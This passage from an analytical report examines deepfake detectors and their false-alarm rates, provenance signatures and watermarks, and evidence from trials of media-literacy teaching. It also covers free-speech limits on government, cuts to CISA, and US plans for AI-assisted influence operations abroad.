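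Cassani, Davinroy and colleagues publish detection scores for very few of the 111 tasks, and they give no false-alarm rates with the scores of 0.71 and 0.47. Aptima also has a commercial interest, since DARPA later hired it to help bring the technology to market. This is a reason to be cautious about the praise for image and audio detection, which has no numbers to support it. The poor results are easier to believe because Aptima had little to gain from publishing them.

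Aptima also tried early versions of the tools with soldiers, police and journalists. These users cared more about explanations than about accuracy or speed. A single combined score confused them, particularly when the tools disagreed, and they preferred to see the conflicting results with an explanation of each. This counts against the combined score that Turek presented as one of MediFor's achievements. Many users also didn't know which tool suited which file, so they ran them all.

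### The handover after 2024

DARPA funds research and expects others to turn it into products. In *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024), the agency announced a public catalogue of SemaFor's open-source tools and an open competition, AI FORCE, to build better detectors of AI-generated images. Contestants must separate fully synthetic images from authentic ones, and "authentic" can include pictures edited without AI, so the Grant picture would count.

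In March 2025 DARPA signed a research agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes. According to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), the institute took over AI FORCE and would award research grants at academic conferences. Two months later Aptima (2025) announced a DARPA contract to explore how to get the tools into commercial products, but named no product or customer. Laura Cassani, who led Aptima's evaluation of SemaFor, also oversees the transfer of its tools through the institute, so an outside evaluator would be useful.

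The catalogue is out of date. DARPA announced it on 14 March 2024 and promised to add tools as they matured, but in August 2026 *About Analytic Catalog* still gave 19 March 2024 as the date of its last update. One text detector covers models up to GPT-3.5. The splicing detector's latest weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, date from December 2020. A tool for identifying image generators was trained on data that predates StyleGAN3 and diffusion models, the type behind many later image generators. The source code for four audio tools is still listed as "to be published soon".

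DARPA was also passing tools to government agencies, which may have newer versions. Anyone relying on the public catalogue in late 2026 would be using tools made to detect fakes from several years ago.

### Can detection keep up with new generators?

The StyleGAN3 experiment is the best evidence that a detector can catch fakes from a new generator, but Aptima's results on newer video are the best evidence in these evaluations that it often doesn't. The difference probably depends on how much the new generator resembles the old ones, because a detector learns the traces in its training examples. If the new generator leaves similar traces, the detector may work on the first day. Otherwise, researchers need to collect samples and retrain it, and the forger has the advantage until they finish.

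Detectors can also fail for reasons unrelated to the generator's age. *ImageAttributionBench* (2026) tested tools that identify which generator made an image. Their average accuracy was 90.4% when the training and test images covered the same subjects, but around 45.6% when the subjects differed. Tools trained on pictures of cats did worse the less a test image resembled a cat, which suggests that they had learned features of cats as well as the generators' traces. Naming the generator is harder than deciding whether an image is fake, so these figures don't mean that ordinary detectors are wrong half the time, but they show that a high benchmark score can depend heavily on test material that looks like the training material.

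Real files are also messier than laboratory ones. The News Media Coalition's *Deepfakes at industrial scale* warns that even strong detectors can struggle with files that have been compressed, re-uploaded or slightly edited, as most videos that spread online have been. It also describes a government plan to test detectors against real-world threats. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, found much the same in its consultations with people who use detection tools. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak report that the tools still underperform in practice, partly because they explain too little and fit local circumstances poorly.

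Publishing detectors also has a drawback, because a forger can download them and keep adjusting a fake until it passes. Turek told AFCEA's forum that the government wanted these tools to become widely available. That makes sense because newspapers and small police forces can't build their own.

The evidence suggests that deepfake generators have the advantage over detectors for now. Detection can still make forgery harder and catch careless work, especially if defenders constantly retrain their detectors. The state of the public catalogue suggests that this retraining is hard to sustain once a program's funding ends.

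### What a flag is worth

Even an up-to-date detector can flag more real items than fakes when fakes are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency checks 10,000 items, of which 100, or 1%, are fake. Its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real items. It therefore flags 95 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real items, so only about 16% of the 590 flagged items are fake.

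Across these variations, the result depends heavily on how common fakes are and on the false-alarm rate. The 71% in one row is Aptima's average for deepfake video, and the other inputs are assumptions.

| Share of items that are fake | Fakes caught | Real items wrongly flagged | Share of flagged items that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 71% | 5% | 13% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.5% | 66% |
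| 50% | 95% | 5% | 95% |

The first row is quite good for triage. An analyst has to examine 590 items instead of 10,000 and will still see 95 of the 100 fakes. It would be terrible for automatic removal, because five of every six deleted items would be real. Some would be genuine news footage, and deleting it would add to the distrust that an attacker may want to create.

Turek's comparison with spam filters works well for triage, because a spam filter puts suspicious messages in a folder where the owner can easily rescue the good ones. But spam makes up a large share of email, while deepfakes are probably a small share of what a platform or intelligence agency scans, so a media detector needs a much lower false-alarm rate for its flags to be equally trustworthy. Cutting that rate from 5% to 0.5% raises the share of flagged items that are fake far more than catching the last few fakes would.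 A probability of detection is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

The last row represents an analyst who already has reason to suspect a file, perhaps because it came from an account with a record of posting fakes. The same detector is far more informative in this case, so it makes sense to use it after other evidence has narrowed the search.

### Provenance records and the truth of a message

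As an alternative to detecting fakes, honest publishers can attach a provenance record to genuine files. This digitally signed note lists the device or program that made the file and any later edits. The approach doesn't have to keep up with generators because it depends on the signature, not on how the picture looks. However, Aptima noted in 2025 that the internet at large had yet to adopt the necessary tools and standards. As long as most genuine files have no record, a missing one isn't evidence that a file is fake.

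Watermarking instead marks the synthetic material. The generator hides a signal in its output, and a decoder later looks for it. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that ordinary JPEG compression can remove some older image watermarks. Newer ones use neural networks trained to make the mark survive such processing, but an attacker can still remove it by adding noise to the picture and having a diffusion model clean it up, which leaves a similar picture. A state that runs its own generator can also leave the watermark out. Signed records therefore look more useful against a hostile government, particularly for official statements. If Ukrainians had expected every presidential video to carry a valid signature, the fake Zelensky surrender video would have stood out for lacking one.

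None of these methods establishes whether a message is true. Both true and false stories can use genuine or AI-generated images. After the chemical attack on Ghouta, a perfect detector could have shown that the footage was unaltered, but not who fired the rockets or whether someone had staged the scene. US Central Command could refute the claim about the USS Abraham Lincoln without a detector because it knew the ship's location.

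## Public education, free speech and government responses

No detector can establish whether a story is true, so a person has to judge it. Much of the advice AFCEA has published on disinformation since 2023 is about improving that judgment. Trials suggest that teaching helps, although the effects of short lessons are small and fade, and some lessons also make people doubt true news. Education is also politically attractive because the US government may teach people to judge claims but has very little power to suppress false ones.

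### What AFCEA's contributors recommend

John Gilligan and Hannah Becker wrote the Cyber Committee's 2023 white paper, *Digital Chatter*. The committee treats false information as a kind of cyberattack. Employers already train staff to recognise phishing emails, but few courses prepare them for "cognitive attacks", according to AFCEA's *Committee Corner White Paper*, the column that introduced the paper. The committee says heavy users of social media are no more resistant to such attacks than other people. It recommends teaching digital media literacy to all generations to strengthen "cognitive resilience".

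The comparison with phishing is limited. An employer can count how many staff click on a fake phishing email, but it has no equally neutral way to grade them on disputed political claims.

In *Mis/Disinformation*, Becker and Trisha Wyman explain better judgment using psychology's distinction between automatic "system 1" thinking and deliberate "system 2" thinking. False stories often stir up fear or desire, and people who stay in system 1 are more likely to believe them. Becker and Wyman therefore advise readers to calm down, learn how manipulators exploit biases, and check a claim by another route. For example, a parent told by a caller that their son is in trouble and needs money can phone the son, and someone who gets a text message saying they owe money can call the number on their bank statement.

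The article's best advice is to check a message through a separate channel, because this works however good the fake is. The officials who received messages in Marco Rubio's cloned voice could have protected themselves by calling the State Department, even if they heard nothing wrong with the voice. But people can't check news events this way. Someone who sees a video of a burning aircraft carrier can only compare sources and decide which to trust.

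Becker and Wyman's podcast episode, *Going Beyond Fake News*, also offered listeners advice on how not to fall for false stories.

*Combating the Infodemic Outbreak*, a Signal article by Jontz and Underwood, reports the view of Andy Norman, a guest on the third episode, that the mind has a kind of immune system against bad information, which can fail badly in the wrong surroundings. He argues that people are poor at spotting their own false beliefs and need others to do it for them. Norman thinks scientists do this well because they constantly test each other's ideas, while followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory discourage certain questions and lose the ability to spot false beliefs. He recommends calming heated conversations, ignoring clickbait and starting with children. A colleague of his has pupils invent their own conspiracy theories, present them to each other and discuss what they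 learned.

Jontz and Underwood quote only Norman, and they say in their own voice that brains have "an innate ability to discern false information". Their evidence that the method works is his account of an Air Force base in Tennessee, where his group taught a divided workforce to find common ground. His account is encouraging, but the article includes no before-and-after measurement or comparison with another base.

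The Cyber Committee has since turned to other subjects. In May 2026 it published a paper on cyber warfare, to which Becker again contributed. AFCEA's *From the Desk of the Cyber Committee, September 2026* (2026), the column introducing the paper, covers AI, quantum computing and critical infrastructure but doesn't mention disinformation.

### Does the training work?

Norman is confident that people can learn not to believe lies. The description of another podcast he appeared on, World That Just Might Work's *Can we build immunity to mis- & dis-information?*, promises "solid evidence" that they can. Randomised trials partly support this claim.

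Andrew Guess and colleagues tested one of the cheapest methods, a short list of tips Facebook had shown its users for spotting false news. They reported in PNAS in 2020 that the tips widened the gap between the perceived accuracy of mainstream and false headlines by 26.5% in the United States and by 17.5% in a highly educated online sample in India. The effect was still measurable several weeks later in the American sample but not in the Indian one. In a largely rural part of northern India, the tips had no effect.

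Another method, often called inoculation or "prebunking", is to warn people about a manipulative technique before they meet it. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false dilemmas, tested them on about 6,500 people and then ran them as advertisements on YouTube. In a 2022 paper in Science Advances, they report that viewers became about 5% better at recognising the techniques when asked within a day. Even a 5% improvement could be worthwhile, because showing the videos to millions of people would be cheap. But the YouTube test measured whether people could name a technique, which is easier than resisting it in a story they want to believe.

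Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported in Nature Communications in 2025 that inoculation by text or video could still work after a month, based on five experiments with nearly 11,800 people. Inoculation by game wore off sooner, and reminders helped the effects last.

The most encouraging trial involved much more teaching. Priyadarshi Amar and colleagues worked with a state agency in Bihar, India, on a four-month school course about health misinformation, with 13,500 students in 583 villages. They reported in the American Political Science Review in 2025 that students who were offered the course became better at telling true claims from false ones. The improvement was still present four months after the course ended, and had spread to political claims the course didn't cover. The students' parents improved too, which fits Norman's idea that people correct one another. Giving people a few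 tips had no effect in another rural part of India, so the amount of teaching probably matters a great deal.

The main worry is that training may teach people to distrust everything. Emma Hoes and colleagues tested this on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong (Nature Human Behaviour, 2024). Fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones.

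This side effect can outweigh the benefit because most of what people read is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees 100 stories, of which 5 are false. Before a lesson she believes 40% of the false stories and 80% of the true ones, and afterwards she believes 30% and 77%. She now believes 1.5 false stories instead of 2, but also nearly three fewer true ones, which would help an attacker who wanted to spread general distrust.

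The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that misinformation makes up a small share of online content and is concentrated among people already inclined to believe it. If so, most students would gain little from becoming more suspicious, and the people who most need a course on misinformation may be the least willing to take it. A good course would therefore have to teach people which sources deserve trust, and its designers would have to test it on true stories as well as false ones.

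None of these trials involved a cloned voice on the telephone or a foreign intelligence service that kept changing its methods. In The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Media Literacy Isn’t Enough Anymore*, a writer who used to recommend media literacy as the solution says it is still essential but no longer sufficient, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

### What the First Amendment leaves to government

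Shea wanted the government to do some of the persuading itself, and wrote in his column that the US Information Agency, which promoted American values during the Cold War and closed in 1999, "deserves a second look". The First Amendment doesn't stop the government from broadcasting its own views to foreigners. Constitutional problems arise when officials try to stop Americans from saying something, or pressure a company to do it for them.

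Signal's third podcast episode, *Combating Misinformation Without Compromising Speech Rights*, covered what AFCEA describes as "First Amendment-friendly measures that organizations can take". Norman and Gilligan discussed where protecting free speech ends and ensuring true speech begins. The word "organizations" matters because the First Amendment restrains the government and not private firms, so a company may delete a false post from its own platform.

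The US government has little power to restrict false political speech. Jeff Kosseff, who teaches cybersecurity law at the US Naval Academy, told the newsletter Public that over about a century the Supreme Court has built strong protections for speech, with only a handful of exceptions. A false political claim usually falls under none of them, even when an American is repeating something a foreign government invented.

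The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Congressional testimony* makes a related point about the "marketplace of ideas", in which the public, not an outside authority, decides what an idea is worth. The witness also told lawmakers that the Defense Department "is not well-positioned to address this threat comprehensively", a criticism relevant to Signal's readers, who mostly work for or sell to that department.

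This explains much of education's appeal to AFCEA's contributors. The host of A World That Just Might Work reasoned similarly when introducing Norman's episode, saying that a society can either stop the lies or stop people from believing them, and that stopping the lies is nearly impossible in a free society.

### Was INCAS a censorship tool?

MRC Free Speech America's *Initiative #10* accuses the Defense Department of using DARPA's INCAS program to create "a censorship algorithm". MRC, a conservative advocacy group, included the accusation in a report on 57 "censorship initiatives" that it attributes to the Biden administration. *Initiative #10* says that DARPA arranged to get data from Twitter, that the software profiled users by their "moral and sacred values", and that the army then used the software in a NATO campaign against false information.

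DARPA's stated purpose was to help analysts detect and track geopolitical influence campaigns. That work requires social media data, so an agreement with Twitter would be unsurprising and isn't evidence of censorship. MRC's summary cites no post that was deleted because of INCAS. It also combines an accusation of censorship (deleting posts) with one of propaganda (covertly trying to "change narratives online"). The concern about propaganda has more basis, because software that works out which values move an audience could help someone design an American influence campaign as well as help an analyst understand a Russian one.

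### The cuts at CISA

The charge of censorship had larger consequences for CISA, the cybersecurity agency whose guide to election interference was the starting point for Signal's 2024 feature. The Trump administration proposed ending CISA's election security program in its budget for fiscal year 2027. According to CyberMaterial, the administration argued that CISA had put censorship and self-promotion ahead of its real job of protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure. Under President Biden, CISA had said that it never ran censorship programs and that it had ended its work on misinformation, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

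Signal covered the proposal in April 2026 in *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*. The figure is correct, but Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) explains that transfers within the budget and other adjustments bring the net reduction to about $360 million. The Next Web's *Trump’s FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security* reports that the proposal would also eliminate about 860 positions at an agency that had already lost about a third of its staff in 14 months.

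CPO Magazine reports that Congress reduced the cut proposed in the previous request from $491 million to $135 million. No final decision on the 2027 cut was found. Clark and Mannix (2026) still described it as a proposal on 19 October in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its 2027 funding bills on 12 November, six weeks into that fiscal year.

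Some of the earlier cuts affected work that had little to do with judging what Americans say. In March 2025 CISA ended about $10 million a year in funding for the Center for Internet Security, some of which was for helping state and local election officials (AP News, *Trump administration halts funding for two cybersecurity efforts, including one for elections*, 2025). Gilligan, who co-wrote AFCEA's white paper, runs the centre. Spotlight PA (2025) obtained a letter in which Al Schmidt, Pennsylvania's top election official, warned that withdrawing this kind of support would "make elections less secure". He wrote that he had seen CISA's work prevent security incidents and help officials deal with them.

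The administration also defunded a State Department centre that countered foreign information manipulation, calling it a threat to free speech. Matt Jordan said on a Penn State podcast that the centre had exposed a major Russian campaign in Africa and worked with about two dozen countries. By his account, the government gave up some of the work abroad that Shea wanted it to expand.

### American influence operations abroad

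The same government has also been looking for ways to expand its own influence operations. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) describes a wish list of technology that US Special Operations Command hoped to buy within five to seven years. It includes a system of AI agents with specialised roles that would "increase the scale of influence operations". The command wanted to "control narratives and influence audiences in real time" and to "suppress dissenting arguments" among foreign audiences. The list is not evidence that the command has used any of this technology.

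US law and Pentagon policy generally forbid military propaganda aimed at Americans. The command's spokesman told Biddle that its operations do not target Americans and that people oversee the AI and make the decisions. But a post written for readers in Manila can reach Americans within seconds, so a rule about the intended audience can't guarantee that Americans won't see it.

The National Security Council, which advises the president, now has a director of cognitive advantage. Shawn Chenoweth, the first to hold the post, told The Cipher Brief that his job is to give the president an "information option" alongside diplomacy, force and economic pressure. One of his examples is persuading a terrorist to visit a different café, where an arrest or strike would be less risky. He judges success by whether the people who can take the desired action do so, which is a better test than counting posts.

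Chenoweth deals mainly with foreign audiences and says the government shouldn't try to influence Americans. He thinks officials overuse the word "disinformation", because many hostile messages express values or opinions their authors sincerely hold. He would rather argue with these people than silence them, and recalls that shutting down obscure extremists sometimes made them famous.

He is much less cautious about AI. He says that if you expect to review every message in an AI-driven world, you are "out of your mind", and he would give the software general themes and let it talk to foreign audiences. That is hard to reconcile with the Special Operations Command's assurance of human oversight. If people approve only the themes, nobody will check each message for false claims or poor targeting before it goes out.

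Many officers also want faster approval. Small Wars Journal's *What Strategy Demands from Influence Practitioners* (2026), co-written by army colonel John Wilcox, begins with an invented case in which a truthful reply to a deepfake waits more than 72 hours for legal review while three million people watch the fake. It proposes setting limits in advance and letting officers act freely within them. This makes sense for a truthful correction, but with thousands of AI-written messages it would remove a check just as mistakes became easier to make.

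Chenoweth and Wilcox's article both use spending figures to support their case. Chenoweth estimates that China spends more than $48 billion a year on such activities and the United States perhaps $1.2 billion, a ratio of about 40 to 1. The ratio given in Wilcox's article is 10 to 1. These estimates differ so much that they must measure different things, and neither is a sound basis for a budget.

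### Taiwan trains its journalists

Taiwan has tried a form of education that demands less of the general public, working with local media to train journalists to identify AI-generated fakes with AI tools, image searches and video analysis. The training responds to Chinese campaigns that use AI to produce a continuous stream of false material intended to overwhelm Taiwan's fact-checkers. Maj. Christopher Keohane describes this effort in a 2025 thesis, which the US Air Force's Air University summarises in *Artificial Intelligence, Synthetic Media, and Defensive Measures for Generative Adversarial Networks*.

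Journalists have the time and a professional reason to check a story, and one correction can reach many readers. They also know local politics well enough to notice a real photo with a false caption, which DARPA's detectors often missed. The approach doesn't require the government to forbid anyone from speaking, so an American version could probably avoid most of the First Amendment problem. But it depends on people trusting the journalists, and a reader who already believes the press works for the governing party may take a correction as further proof of that.
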